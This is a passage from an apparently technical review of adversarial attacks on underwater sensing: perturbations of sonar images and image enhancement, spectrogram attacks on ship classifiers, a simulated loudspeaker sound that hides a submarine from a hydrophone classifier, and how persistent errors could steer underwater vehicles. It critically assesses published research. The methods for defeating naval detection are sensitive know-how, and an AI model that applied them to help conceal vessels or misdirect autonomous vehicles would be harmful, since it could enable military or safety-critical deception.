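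To decide how to adjust each factor, LASA extends the usual gradient calculation by one step. Write $J$ for the classifier's loss, to keep it apart from the sound loss $L$. For the reflectivity of one pixel, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \rho} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial I}\,\cos\theta\; L .$$

An ordinary pixel attack uses the slope $\partial J/\partial I$. Multiplying this slope by $\cos\theta\,L$ gives the effect on $J$ of a change in the seabed material.

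The resulting changes differ from those of an ordinary attack because the factors multiply. Making the seabed 5% more reflective raises a bright pixel from 200 to 210 but a dark one only from 20 to 21, whereas the fast gradient sign method would usually change both by the same amount. A change in relief also affects the angle at neighbouring points. Sound loss depends mainly on distance, so a realistic change to it would brighten or darken a whole strip of the image parallel to the vehicle's track.

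Splitting the image into factors helps make the result realistic only if the factors must also stay within believable limits, for example by varying smoothly from one pixel to the next. If the reflectivity of every pixel can take any value, the attacker can produce any image by dividing the desired brightness by $\cos\theta\,L$. Lei and colleagues impose smoothness on the factors when they estimate them from real images, and an attack could do the same.

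The LASA team assembled its own set of side-scan sonar images in three classes and attacked ResNet-101, a standard image classifier. A single-step attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 7.31%, and a multi-step attack reduced it to 0%. Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong class succeeded 97.03% of the time.

With three equally common classes, guessing would be right about a third of the time. Accuracy under the single-step attack was far below that, so the attack pushed images into wrong classes rather than just making them hard to read. The targeted result is less impressive than it would be with more classes, because each image had only two possible wrong classes.

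Ma and colleagues describe LASA as far better than existing attacks, which according to Aubard and colleagues included the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. This is a little surprising, because projected gradient descent alone often brings an undefended classifier's accuracy close to 0% when the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. A large gap may therefore mean that the rival attacks had unfavourable settings.

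All the reported results come from altering image data, not from perturbations made in water. LASA is therefore a digital attack whose changes are based on a physical model. It could guide a later experiment with real materials, but its success rates don't apply to such an experiment.

### Attacks on underwater image enhancement

Underwater photographs come out tinted, hazy and low in contrast because water scatters light and absorbs some colours faster than others. Many systems correct this with an enhancement network, which produces a clearer image for a person or another network to use. An attacker who can make the enhancement fail may not have to attack the detector.

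In *Unrevealed Threats*, Zhai, He and colleagues (2024) attacked five image-enhancement networks with full knowledge of each, using three public collections of underwater photographs. Their Pixel Attack uses projected gradient descent to find the change to the murky photograph that moves the enhanced version as far as possible from a good reference picture. The Color Shift Attack does the same but counts only differences in colour, not brightness. Both usually ran for 20 steps of 2 grey levels, with a nominal limit of 8 grey levels (8/255).

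Zhai and colleagues report picture quality in decibels. Converted into typical error per pixel, their results for one of the collections are as follows.

| Enhancement network | Error without attack (grey levels) | Error under attack (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysicalNN | 13 | 22 |
| SCNet | 10 | 38 |
| ADMNNet | 12 | 41 |
| UHD | 19 | 42 |
| FUnIEGAN | 11 | 119 |

An error of 119 levels is almost half the range from black to white, so the attack must have destroyed most of the enhanced picture. PhysicalNN was much less affected. Results also varied between image collections. The FUnIEGAN results on a second collection conflict, with one table listing a quality of 20.1 decibels under attack and another listing 7.5, apparently for the same test.

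The Color Shift Attack mostly tinted the output and left its content recognisable, while the Pixel Attack changed the lighting and sometimes added artefacts. Perturbations limited to 1/255 or 2/255 had hardly any effect.

The perturbations were probably larger than the stated limit of 8 levels out of 255. A change within that limit cannot reduce the similarity between the original and altered photographs below 30.1 decibels. For four of the five networks, the reported values are between 28.3 and 29.8 after only five steps, which implies a typical change of 8 to 10 levels. The study's formula limits the total change, but its printed algorithm limits only each step. If the software followed the algorithm, 20 steps could move a pixel by as much as 48 levels. Comparing the results with those of other attacks at 8/255 is therefore risky.

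Zhai and colleagues found that random noise did little harm to any of the five networks. However, the uniform noise was probably weaker overall than the computed perturbation, as in van Lier and colleagues' test. Its typical size was 4.6 levels, perhaps half that of the computed perturbation or less, so direction may not explain the whole difference in harm.

Retraining the networks on attacked photographs reduced their error under attack. In the best case, FUnIEGAN's error fell from 119 levels to about 39, still well above the 11 levels it had with no attack.

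The study measured only picture quality, with no detector after the enhancement step, so it doesn't show whether enhancement would pass the error on to a detector or make it worse. Enhancement stretches contrast, which can enlarge a small perturbation before it reaches the detector. An attacker who knows both networks can also compute gradients through the whole chain. But a colour shift that ruins the quality score may barely affect a detector that relies on outlines, and some enhancement networks may smooth fine perturbations away.

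A direct test would attack the same detector with and without image enhancement, giving the attacker full knowledge of each version. Computing a perturbation against the detector alone and then turning enhancement on would be misleading, since the attack might fail only because it wasn't designed for the combined system.

### Is the sea itself adversarial?

Some recent surveys describe natural ocean conditions as adversarial. Omeke and colleagues write that the ocean "creates naturally adversarial inputs". Their examples are whale and dolphin calls that resemble machinery, bubbles from ship wakes that produce false targets, layers of water at different temperatures that bend sound, and glowing organisms that trigger optical sensors. They say that these conditions raise false alarms by 40%, cause complete loss of tracking in 15% of difficult scenarios, and lead systems to mistake 25% of biological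 sounds for mechanical ones.

These numbers are weak support. Omeke and colleagues take them from two earlier surveys of underwater sound recognition and don't say which models or waters the numbers apply to. A 40% rise in false alarms could mean 14 a day instead of 10, or 1,400 instead of 1,000. None of the three figures comes from a comparison between natural interference and a computed perturbation.

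The sea can cause serious failures without any attacker. Aubard and colleagues describe a pipeline detector with an average precision of 98% on its training images and only 15% on images from the same sonar at the same site on another day and at another altitude. Some of the drop is probably overfitting, since models nearly always do better on images they have trained on, but the detector could still hardly use the new images. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) treats this kind of mismatch between training and operating conditions as a structural feature of the sea and calls it distribution shift, a more accurate term than "adversarial".

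*UnderwaterVLA* (2025), for example, tested a navigation system in a tank by dimming the lights and adding fine powder, which raised the cloudiness of the water from 0.5 to 18 on a standard scale. The researchers chose the amount of powder but not the position of each grain, which an attacker would choose to cause the most errors in the network.

Natural interference is also much easier to see than an adversarial perturbation of similar L2 size. In an image of 1,024 lines and 1,024 columns with an average brightness of 100, seven black lines have about the same L2 size as a change of 8 levels to every pixel. A viewer would notice the lines, and a simple program could count them.

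Training a detector on images from more sites, seasons and altitudes should help it handle murky water and unfamiliar seabeds. Like training on random noise, though, this probably offers little protection against a computed perturbation. A detector hardened against faint pixel changes may still fail in a storm.

Some perturbations fall between natural interference and adversarial attack. An attacker could wait for the weather in which a detector performs worst, or release bubbles where they do the most harm. Such interference looks natural, but it becomes adversarial if the attacker chooses it by testing the options against a model. Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, also combine the two by computing perturbations that resemble dropped sonar lines, which they use to retrain a detector.

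### Too little data

Nearly every result on sonar images comes from a small dataset. Among the public side-scan sets that Aubard and colleagues list, one for mines has 1,170 images, one for pipes and platforms has 627, and one for shipwrecks has 286 from 24 sites. A set of seabed types has more than 434,000 images, but they show sediment and marine life rather than the man-made objects most detectors look for. Sonar images have no shared benchmark like those for ordinary photographs.

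Image counts can also be misleading. A public dataset for detecting walls has 7,904 images, but 6,243 of them come from one video of just under seven minutes. That is about 15 images per second, so thousands of successful attacks on them may amount to only a few independent ones.

Labelled underwater images are scarce mainly because of cost. According to Omeke and colleagues, a research ship costs $20,000 to $50,000 a day, and most underwater projects have only 1,000 to 10,000 labelled examples. They estimate that an underwater collection the size of ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled photographs, would cost $27.1 million, but their own figures suggest that this is much too low. They allow $4.7 million for labelling, which at two minutes an image would take about 467,000 hours. That is $10 an hour, yet elsewhere they put a marine biologist's time at $200 to $500 an hour. Owners also have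 reasons not to share their data, because surveys are expensive and naval images may be secret.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Training with Noise Adversarial Network*, had already named scarce data and noise as the two main difficulties in sonar detection, and said that both cause overfitting. Overfitting makes attack results harder to interpret. A classifier that has learned the quirks of a few hundred scenes may be easier to fool than one trained on many seabeds, so LASA's 0% might reflect the small dataset as well as the strength of the attack. Radar researchers shared the MSTAR images and could check whether networks relied on the background, but sonar researchers mostly compare results from different images, sonars and classes.

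The scarcity of sonar images also hinders attackers. Without access to the target model, an attacker needs sonar images to train a substitute, and images from another make of sonar may not be similar enough. But if the defender trains on one of the few public datasets, the attacker can download it too. In Manasut and colleagues' experiments on ships, attacks worked better when the attacker and defender shared training images. Such overlap could be a particular problem for small sonar projects.

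Simulation is a cheaper source of images, although Aubard and colleagues judge that simulated side-scan images still fall short of real ones. Blanford and Williams compared the two in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, using a sonar that works in air so they could position it precisely. They recorded 32 scenes, and their calibration was good enough to place a real target on a simulated background or the reverse. The same setup would suit a first physical test of a sonar perturbation. Researchers could compute a change to a target's surface, build it, and measure how much of the predicted effect remained, without paying for a ship.

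No new attack on sonar images seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *T-ADD* (2025), concerns full-knowledge attacks on networks that use signals from an array of sensors, rather than images of the seabed, to estimate the direction a signal comes from.

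## Perturbations carried by underwater sound

Classifiers for passive listening usually work from spectrograms. An attacker with digital access can alter a spectrogram in the same way as a photograph, but an attacker with only physical access must produce a sound that still misleads the classifier after travelling through the water.

### From sound to picture

A hydrophone measures water pressure thousands of times a second. Software cuts the recording into short windows, which usually overlap, and fades each one in and out so that the cuts don't create false frequencies. A Fourier transform then gives the power at each frequency. For frequency row $\ell$ and window $m$, the value in decibels is

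$$S_{\ell,m} = 10\log_{10}\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{W-1} w_k\, s_{mH+k}\, e^{-2\pi i \ell k/W}\Big|^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the recorded pressure, $W$ the number of measurements in a window, $w$ the fade, and $H$ the step between the starts of consecutive windows. Each window becomes one column of the spectrogram. Time runs from left to right, and brightness shows power. A generator's steady hum appears as a horizontal line.

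Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, prepared recordings from hydrophones about 100 metres deep off Canada's Pacific coast in this way. They used 20,000 measurements a second and 512 in each window, so a column covers 26 milliseconds and a five-second clip becomes about 390 columns and 257 rows. They then resized the picture to 224 or 256 pixels square, because the networks had first been trained on ordinary photographs. A variant called the Mel spectrogram merges high frequencies into fewer rows and keeps more detail at low ones. It gave better results with all three networks they trained on their own collection.

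Published accuracy figures for ship classifiers need some caution because a network can apparently learn to recognise the individual vessel instead of its type, as with the MSTAR tanks. Most of the figures come from two public collections, ShipsEar, with about 3 hours of sound from 90 recordings, and DeepShip, with 47 hours from 265 ships. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (Soti, Sone and colleagues, 2026) reports 99% accuracy on the usual split of ShipsEar into training and test clips, but cites another study that reached only 64% to 70% when no recording contributed clips to both sets. On DeepShip, Hashemi and colleagues got 69% to 71% when the same ship could appear in both training and test data, and 58% to 59% when it could not.

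### Altering the spectrogram directly

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on classifiers trained on the ShipsEar and DeepShip collections. ShipsEar has five classes, including background noise, and DeepShip has four (cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs). The classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet169, and two transformers, STM and UATRT. The input to each was a Mel spectrogram of a five-second clip, represented as a grid of 512 by 128 values.

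The attacker had full knowledge of each network and changed the grid directly, using either the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. The limits in the table are in the units of the rescaled spectrogram. The figures are accuracies on ShipsEar, where every network scored above 90% without an attack.

| Network | Repeated steps, limit 0.01 | Repeated steps, limit 0.03 | Repeated steps, limit 0.06 | Single step, limit 0.06 |
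|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.8% | 25.4% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet169 | 53.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| STM | 23.3% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 20.1% |
| UATRT | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract gives the fall in accuracy under the stronger repeated attack as "approximately 70%". This must mean percentage points, because a relative fall of 70% from 90% would leave 27%, and every network's accuracy ended below that. On DeepShip, accuracy started at about 78%, and the repeated attack reduced it to nearly zero for three of the four networks.

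Feng and colleagues conclude that small changes harm transformers more than convolutional networks. Some of this difference comes from how they scaled the spectrograms, which had a standard deviation of 1 for the convolutional networks but 0.5 for the transformers. The same limit therefore allowed a change twice as large, relative to the spectrogram, against a transformer. It would be fairer to compare a transformer at a limit of 0.01 with a convolutional network at 0.02. In that comparison, the transformer UATRT keeps 8.1% and the convolutional network DenseNet169 keeps 12.0%, which is nearly the same, although ResNet18, also convolutional, keeps 53.6%. The scaling probably also explains much of their finding that a standard deviation of 1 makes networks more robust.

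They also describe STM as more robust to strong attacks because its accuracy levelled off near 20%. But with five classes of similar size, random guessing would also be about 20% accurate.

MFCCs, which compress the Mel spectrogram further, resisted weak attacks better than the spectrogram did. At a limit of 0.06, though, the convolutional networks still fell below 20% and the transformers below 30%. A limit on MFCCs restricts a different quantity from a limit on the spectrogram, so this comparison doesn't show which input would better resist the same added sound.

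The starting accuracies are probably too high because Feng and colleagues cut the recordings into clips before dividing them into training and test data, so neighbouring clips from one recording could end up in both sets. On unfamiliar ships, the networks would have had less accuracy to lose. The 70-point drop in accuracy therefore shouldn't be taken as the harm the attack would do to a working system, though the attack itself is no weaker. The study also has no comparison with random changes of the same size.

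The study also does not show that the change is inaudible to people. Feng and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible to human hearing because the spectrogram was 14 to 25 decibels stronger than the change. That ratio compares two images, and they did not convert the altered spectrograms back into sound. Making a single-step change six times larger should lower the ratio by about 16 decibels, but the reported values fall by only 7 to 8, which suggests that the calculation compared amplitudes instead of powers.

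The study describes itself as the first on adversarial attacks in underwater target recognition, but two high-school students, Kurtin and Yu, had already attacked a network for the closely related task of detecting whale calls. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on neural network whale classifiers*, they perturbed spectrograms of two-second clips to attack a small network that detected calls with about 93% accuracy. They suggested more realistic attacks on the raw sound as future work.

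### What an added sound can change

An attacker who plays sound into the water can't brighten one spectrogram cell and darken the next as freely as an attacker who edits the spectrogram directly. The spectrogram's windows overlap, so one moment of sound usually affects at least two columns. Darkening a cell also requires a wave that cancels the sound already there.

Suppose the ship's noise has an amplitude of 1 in some cell, and the attacker's sound adds an amplitude of 0.1 at the same frequency. If the two waves rise and fall together, the total is 1.1, an increase of 0.8 decibels. If they are exactly opposed, the total is 0.9, a decrease of 0.9 decibels. In a quiet cell with an amplitude of 0.01, the same sound raises the level by about 20 decibels, whatever its timing.

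A weak sound mostly affects the quiet parts of the spectrogram, where it can only add energy unless the attacker knows the background noise exactly. The fast gradient sign method, by contrast, changes loud and quiet cells by the same amount and lowers some of them.

Such limits can matter a good deal. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), a study of software that senses people and objects through changes in radio signals, found that attacks succeeded less often when the perturbations had to resemble distortions that radio waves can produce. It concludes that unconstrained digital attacks may overstate the practical danger. Its constrained attacks were still digital approximations rather than real transmissions.

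### A second source in the water

In *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024), Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin of the US Naval Postgraduate School took physics into account in designing the attack. They imagined a submarine trying to pass a hydrophone whose software is meant to detect it. A separate loudspeaker, which they call the interferer, plays a sound meant to make the software report that no submarine is present.

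Their simulated water is a flat square, 100 metres on each side. The submarine is 79 metres from the hydrophone and 8 metres from the loudspeaker. By the published coordinates, the loudspeaker lies exactly on the straight line from the submarine to the hydrophone, so the two sounds travel almost the same path. Sound moves through the square according to the wave equation,

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial t^2} = c^2\nabla^2 u + f(t)\,\delta(x-x_i) + g(t)\,\delta(x-x_s).$$

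Here $u$ is the pressure at each point and time, and $c$ is the speed of sound, set at 1,525 metres per second. The submarine at $x_s$ emits $g$, the loudspeaker at $x_i$ emits $f$, and the $\delta$ terms confine each sound's origin to a small spot. Sound that reaches the edge of the square leaves without an echo.

The attacker looks for the $f$ that maximises the classifier's loss on the spectrogram at the hydrophone, subject to this equation. He chooses 6,000 numbers, one for each time step of a one-second sound. The equation determines about 71 million pressure values across the square, and the spectrogram is computed from those at the hydrophone. The search also removes frequencies below 100 hertz from $f$ so that a real loudspeaker could play the sound.

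### Computing the water's response once

A gradient search has to try many versions of the added sound, and the naive method simulates the whole square again for each one. Scoring one sound this way took nearly 7 seconds on the school's computer, or about 13 seconds with the gradient as well.

The shortcut relies on the fact that sounds in this model simply add up. A sound played twice as loud arrives twice as loud, and one sound doesn't disturb another. It is therefore enough to know what reaches the hydrophone after a single click at the loudspeaker. Any other sound is a long series of clicks of different strengths, and what arrives is the sum of their delayed and scaled responses:

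$$s = R_i f + R_s g .$$

$R_i$ and $R_s$ are tables of responses for the loudspeaker and the submarine. Bassett and colleagues computed them by working backwards from the hydrophone, which took about as much computation as one full simulation. After that, each trial needed only a multiplication and a pass through the classifier. Scoring a sound took 0.05 to 0.1 seconds and finding the gradient took 0.11 to 0.15 seconds. The tables made both steps roughly 60 to 140 times faster, and the roughly 2,400 searches took a few hours in total.

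The backward calculation covers every point in the water, so the submarine and loudspeaker could move, but the hydrophone has to stay still. If an AUV carried the hydrophone, the attacker would need a separate calculation for each position along the AUV's track.

### Results in simulation

The classifiers had a simple task. Every source emitted one pure tone at one of 80 frequencies from 10 to 800 hertz. Tones up to 400 hertz counted as the submarine and higher ones as harmless. Bassett and colleagues retrained the last layers of three photograph classifiers on 3,200 spectrograms of these tones with added random noise, and tested them on another 800.

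| Classifier | Accuracy without added sound | Accuracy with added sound |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.75% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 95.88% | 0.125% |

The 0.125% is one spectrogram out of 800. Half of the test tones were harmless, so the attack caused false alarms as well as hiding submarines.

In one example, the submarine emitted a tone at 260 hertz, and Inception V3 was 99.0% confident that it was there. An added sound with about a tenth of the tone's amplitude reduced that confidence to 0.01%. In another, the tone was at 70 hertz, and a sound with nearly a twentieth of its amplitude reduced GoogLeNet's confidence from 95.7% to 0.01%. In decibels, these sounds were

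$$20\log_{10}\tfrac{1}{10} = -20 \quad\text{and}\quad 20\log_{10}\tfrac{1}{20} \approx -26$$

relative to the source, or about 1/100 and 1/400 of its power.

The 70-hertz case shows that the attack doesn't depend on cancelling the submarine's noise. The loudspeaker could not play anything below 100 hertz, so the 70-hertz tone reached the hydrophone at full strength. Faint differences elsewhere in the spectrogram changed the classifier's output, but an operator who looked for the tone would still have found it.

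The two examples don't show how loud the attack usually has to be. Each search started from silence with no upper limit on loudness, checked every ten steps whether the classifier's output had changed, and stopped after at most 100 steps. Bassett and colleagues say that many of the sounds were much weaker than the source, but give no average or maximum. They also didn't test an ordinary sound of the same loudness from the same loudspeaker. The classifiers were robust to random noise, but that noise was strongest in the bands where the tone was strong, so an arbitrary sound in a quiet band might also have caused errors.

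### What a sea trial would have to relax

Probably the least realistic assumption is that the attacker knows the background noise in advance. Bassett and colleagues fitted each added sound to a recording whose noise was already known. At sea, an attacker would have to play the sound before knowing what the noise would be at a distant hydrophone. They list developing a sound that works regardless of the noise as future work.

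The simulated water also has no surface or seabed, so each sound arrives by only one route. In real water, if a loudspeaker and a hydrophone are both 50 metres deep and a kilometre apart, sound reflected from the surface travels about 5 metres further than the direct sound and arrives 3 milliseconds later. A swell that raises the surface by one metre lengthens the reflected path by another 20 centimetres. That matters little at 400 hertz, where a wave is 3.8 metres long, but at 3,000 hertz it is two-fifths of a wavelength, enough to make the two sounds partly cancel instead of reinforcing each other.

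Even without a surface, the simulation may misrepresent the higher frequencies. Its grid points are about a metre apart, while a wave at 3,000 hertz is half a metre long. A simple grid like this one usually needs around ten points per wavelength, which would limit accurate results to roughly 150 hertz. In the 70-hertz example, the researchers point out a visible difference at about 1,150 hertz, well above that limit. They call the grid fairly coarse and the experiments a proof of concept. The search method would work with a finer grid, but there is little reason to expect these particular sounds to work in real water.

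Fixed positions also make the task easier. If the submarine approached the hydrophone at 5 metres per second while the loudspeaker stayed put, a 400-hertz tone from the submarine would arrive 1.3 hertz higher. A sound timed to cancel that tone would drift into reinforcing it and back within a second. A loudspeaker travelling with the submarine would avoid most of this drift, but its sound would still be timed correctly for only one listening position. At a hydrophone on the far side of the submarine, the relative timing of the two sounds would shift by about 10 milliseconds, or four full cycles at 400 hertz.

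Real ships also produce many tones and broad noise at once. Soti and colleagues found that their network recognised passenger ships mainly by very low frequencies, and tugs more by low to middle ones. A small loudspeaker may be unable to produce the lowest of these and would have to mislead the network through the rest of the spectrum. The classifier would also be less reliable even before any attack. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) states that spectrogram classifiers are nearly perfect when recording conditions stay the same, but that their performance collapses when the data mix different distances or environments. A trial would therefore have to count errors with the loudspeaker silent, and with it playing an arbitrary sound as loud as the perturbation.

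Assuming that an attacker knows the sound source is easier to justify than assuming knowledge of the classifier, since a navy can record its own submarine. A first trial could still assume both, to test only how the water affects the perturbation. In the whale study, Kurtin and Yu attacked without direct knowledge of the target network, using a substitute trained on its outputs for more than 54,000 clips. Strong single-step perturbations transferred to the target, but the much fainter ones from DeepFool had no effect on it. If the same holds for ships, an attacker who doesn't know the classifier would need a louder sound, which is also easier to notice.

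### Later work, and what happened in air

No later study appears to have played such a sound in the sea, or to have repeated the simulation with a surface, a seabed and unknown noise. The closest precedents are attacks on speech recognition in air. The perturbations in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) stopped working when a loudspeaker played them across a room. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) dealt with echoes by averaging over responses recorded in many places, much as is done for printed patches. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) generated room responses automatically and reported attacks that worked over a loudspeaker in several environments and were almost unnoticeable to listeners.

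Applied to the submarine, the same idea would mean searching for

$$\max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{R_i,\,R_s,\,\eta}\Big[L\big(\Phi(R_i f + R_s g + \eta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ turns the received sound into a spectrogram and classifies it, $y$ is the right answer, $\eta$ is background noise, and the average runs over many possible noises and states of the sea. The precomputed response would help here, because the attacker could prepare a library of responses and reuse it at every step. But a room changes little while the loudspeaker is playing, whereas waves alter the sea's response from one second to the next. A sound that works across all those conditions would probably have to be louder than −20 decibels, and it might not exist at any loudness that an operator would overlook.

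In *Black Box Universal Adversarial Attack*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find short bursts of noise that make speech recognition software transcribe the wrong words. The bursts are universal, and the search needs no knowledge of the model's internals. An attacker at sea would want both properties, but the bursts were tested on speech software and did not have to travel through water.

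## How a perception error changes an underwater vehicle's course

Most of the attacks described so far end with a wrong output, such as a missed truck or submarine. An AUV acts on such outputs, often for hours before anyone can check its position. Whether it ends up in the wrong place depends on how long the error lasts and how the rest of its software handles the error.

### Wrong labels and wrong courses

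An attack steers a vehicle if it causes a lasting change in the vehicle's path. To test this, researchers can run the same mission with and without the perturbation and measure how far apart the two paths are after the vehicle has had time to correct its course. A single wrong label that causes no more than a brief swerve is not steering. In *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish disruptive attacks, which interrupt what a robot is doing, from steering attacks, which redirect it.

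*Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation* reports that perturbations made a YOLOv5 detector less accurate, especially on small and medium-sized vessels. Despite the paper's title, this result is about detection rather than navigation. A ship whose camera missed a vessel might still hold a safe course, because its radar showed the vessel or the detector found it again a second later.

### From sensor to fins

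A sensor reading passes through four stages before it affects the fins and thrusters. Perception software turns the data into a description of the surroundings, such as a pipeline 26 metres to the left. State estimation combines readings over time to work out the vehicle's position, speed and heading. The planner chooses a route or manoeuvre, and the controller sets the fins and thrusters to carry it out.

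Neural networks are most common in the first stage. *Design and Implementation of a Peer-to-Peer Communication, Modular and Decentral YellowCube UUV* (2025) describes a vehicle that measures its own motion with conventional instruments. A Doppler velocity log bounces sound off the seabed to measure speed, and an inertial unit senses rotation and acceleration. Software adds up the movements to estimate the vehicle's position, a method called dead reckoning. Altering a sonar image could change only the estimated positions of other things, such as the pipeline the vehicle is following or a rock it has to avoid, and would not change the vehicle's estimate of its own position.

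State estimation weakens brief errors. The usual method, a Kalman filter, predicts the next value and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. In its simplest form,

$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\,(z - \hat{x}^-),$$

where $\hat{x}^-$ is the prediction, $z$ the reading, and $K$ a number between 0 and 1. Suppose $K$ is 0.1 and the vehicle is tracking its distance from a pipeline, which stays the same. One reading that is 10 metres wrong shifts the estimate by 1 metre, and after 20 correct readings only 12 centimetres of that remain. If every reading is 1 metre wrong, the first shifts the estimate by just 10 centimetres, but after 20 the estimate is off by 88. Many filters also discard readings that are far from the prediction, which would stop the 10-metre error but probably not the 1-metre one.

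The controller and the vehicle's inertia further reduce the effect of brief errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for 3D Path-Following and Collision Avoidance* (2020), Havenstrm, Rasheed and San passed the commands for a simulated AUV's fins through a low-pass filter, so that abrupt commands had little effect. An AUV also takes time to turn. Suppose it is moving at 1.5 metres per second and can turn by 5 degrees per second. If a false obstacle makes the software order a 45-degree turn for one second, the vehicle turns 5 degrees, spends the next second turning back, and ends up about 13 centimetres to one side of its original path.

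Planning can have the opposite effect, because a planner may never revise a decision. If one false alarm makes the vehicle abandon its survey and return to the surface, an error in a single frame changes the rest of the path. Designers can require several detections in a row before the vehicle acts, but it will then react more slowly to real obstacles.

### Ten minutes at 1.5 metres per second

Suppose an AUV travels at 1.5 metres per second for 10 minutes, and its heading is 2 degrees off to the same side throughout. It ends up

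$$1.5 \times 600 \times \sin 2^\circ \approx 31\ \text{m}$$

to the side of its intended line. Now suppose the heading error changes every second, and each new error is independent of the last, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Errors to the left mostly cancel errors to the right, and the typical displacement is only

$$1.5 \times \sin 2^\circ \times \sqrt{600} \approx 1.3\ \text{m}.$$

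The constant error moves the vehicle about 24 times as far, which is the square root of 600. The same arithmetic, with pixels in place of seconds, explains why computed perturbations affected the linear ship detector more than random noise did. To steer a vehicle, an attacker needs errors that keep pushing it in the same direction.

The error can change during the run. The table shows the typical displacement when each random error lasts for a while before a new one replaces it.

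| Duration of each error | Typical displacement after 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.3 m |
| 10 seconds | 4.1 m |
| 1 minute | 9.9 m |
| 10 minutes | 31 m |

A large momentary error diverts a vehicle less effectively than a small lasting one. Even if the vehicle could turn 90 degrees instantly, it would need 21 seconds to move 31 metres sideways. Software can also detect a 90-degree heading error far more easily than a 2-degree one.

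Errors in measured speed add up in the same way. *Seamless Underwater Navigation with Limited Doppler Velocity Log Measurements* (2024) used data from an AUV in the Mediterranean and modelled its velocity log with a constant bias of 0.01 metres per second and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.042 metres per second. In a single reading, the noise is typically about four times as large as the bias. But if a speed estimate had these errors and updated once a second, after 10 minutes the bias would shift the estimated position by 6 metres and the noise by only about 1 metre.

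Attackers can exploit small, persistent errors without attacking a neural network. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) considers an attacker who feeds a ship false satellite positions with slowly growing errors. The autopilot corrects for a drift that isn't there and steers the ship off course.

The 31-metre figure assumes that the vehicle has no independent way to find its position. The YellowCube has an acoustic system that measures its position relative to a fixed beacon, with an error that does not build up over time. *Underwater Robot Pose Estimation Using Acoustic Methods and Intermittent Position Measurements* (2023) reports that such a system stops the drift caused by adding up noisy speed readings. If the acoustic system is poor, the vehicle can surface occasionally to get a more accurate position.

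With a reliable position, the vehicle can correct its course even if the heading error persists. Many vehicles steer towards a point on their line some distance ahead. If that point is 20 metres ahead, a constant 2-degree error pushes the vehicle only

$$20 \times \tan 2^\circ \approx 0.7\ \text{m}$$

off the line, because at that distance the correction exactly balances the error. Without any position measurements, the vehicle would drift by about 3 metres a minute.

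### Following a pipeline

If a vehicle misjudges the position of an object that isn't on its map, knowing its own position doesn't help. In *Verifiably Robust Sonar Perception*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues studied such a case at the University of Pennsylvania. Their simulated underwater vehicle uses a side-facing sonar to follow a pipeline at a fixed distance. The software divides each sonar image into small tiles, and a neural network classifies each tile as showing the pipeline or not. The software then averages the distances to the pipeline tiles and uses the vehicle's height and tilt to calculate the distance along the seabed to the pipeline.

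The Penn team wanted a guarantee that small changes to the sonar image could not cause a large error in this distance. A verification program called Neurify checked whether any perturbation within a given limit could change the network's answer for each tile, and rated the tile safe, unsafe or undetermined. The team then calculated the distance for every combination of answers the network could give for the unsafe and undetermined tiles.

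They found no unsafe tiles. At a limit of 100 per pixel, the average error in distance was 17.9%. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this limit is more than 12 times the usual 8/255. Since no tile was known to be unsafe, much of the error may come from tiles that the program could not classify as safe or unsafe, which would make the figure pessimistic. But the error in some images could be much larger than the average.

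The average true distance was 26.2 metres. If the software always overestimated the distance by 17.9%, a vehicle trying to stay 26.2 metres from the pipeline would settle at about 22.2 metres. If it always underestimated by the same percentage, the vehicle would settle at 31.9 metres. In both cases the displacement would be permanent but would stop growing at 4 to 6 metres, unlike the drift from a heading error. Zhang and colleagues at Penn report errors in distance, not the resulting vehicle paths.

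### Learned controllers and false observations

In some experimental systems, a neural network also controls the vehicle. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and adjusting its weights to increase its reward. Havenstrøm and colleagues trained a network to set an AUV's rudder and elevator fins so that it followed a path and avoided collisions. They began training on a clear path, then gradually added obstacles and finally a current of 0.5 to 1 metre per second.

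Other networks have learned to dock. The controllers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Docking Control of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Patil, Wehbe and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) receive nine numbers that describe the vehicle's position, heading, velocities and thruster speeds, and set the speeds of three thrusters. The best one docked in all 10 simulated test runs, but with so few runs its true success rate could be as low as 74%. In *Learning to Dock* (2025), Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues trained controllers for an eight-thruster vehicle and tested them in simulation with payloads of up to 7 kilograms.

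Currents and payloads change how a vehicle moves. So may the disturbances in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Underwater Navigation with Unknown Disturbances* (Parras and Zazo, 2021), which describes a controller trained to reach a target despite them. An attack on a controller's observations instead changes the information it receives. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) defines this as

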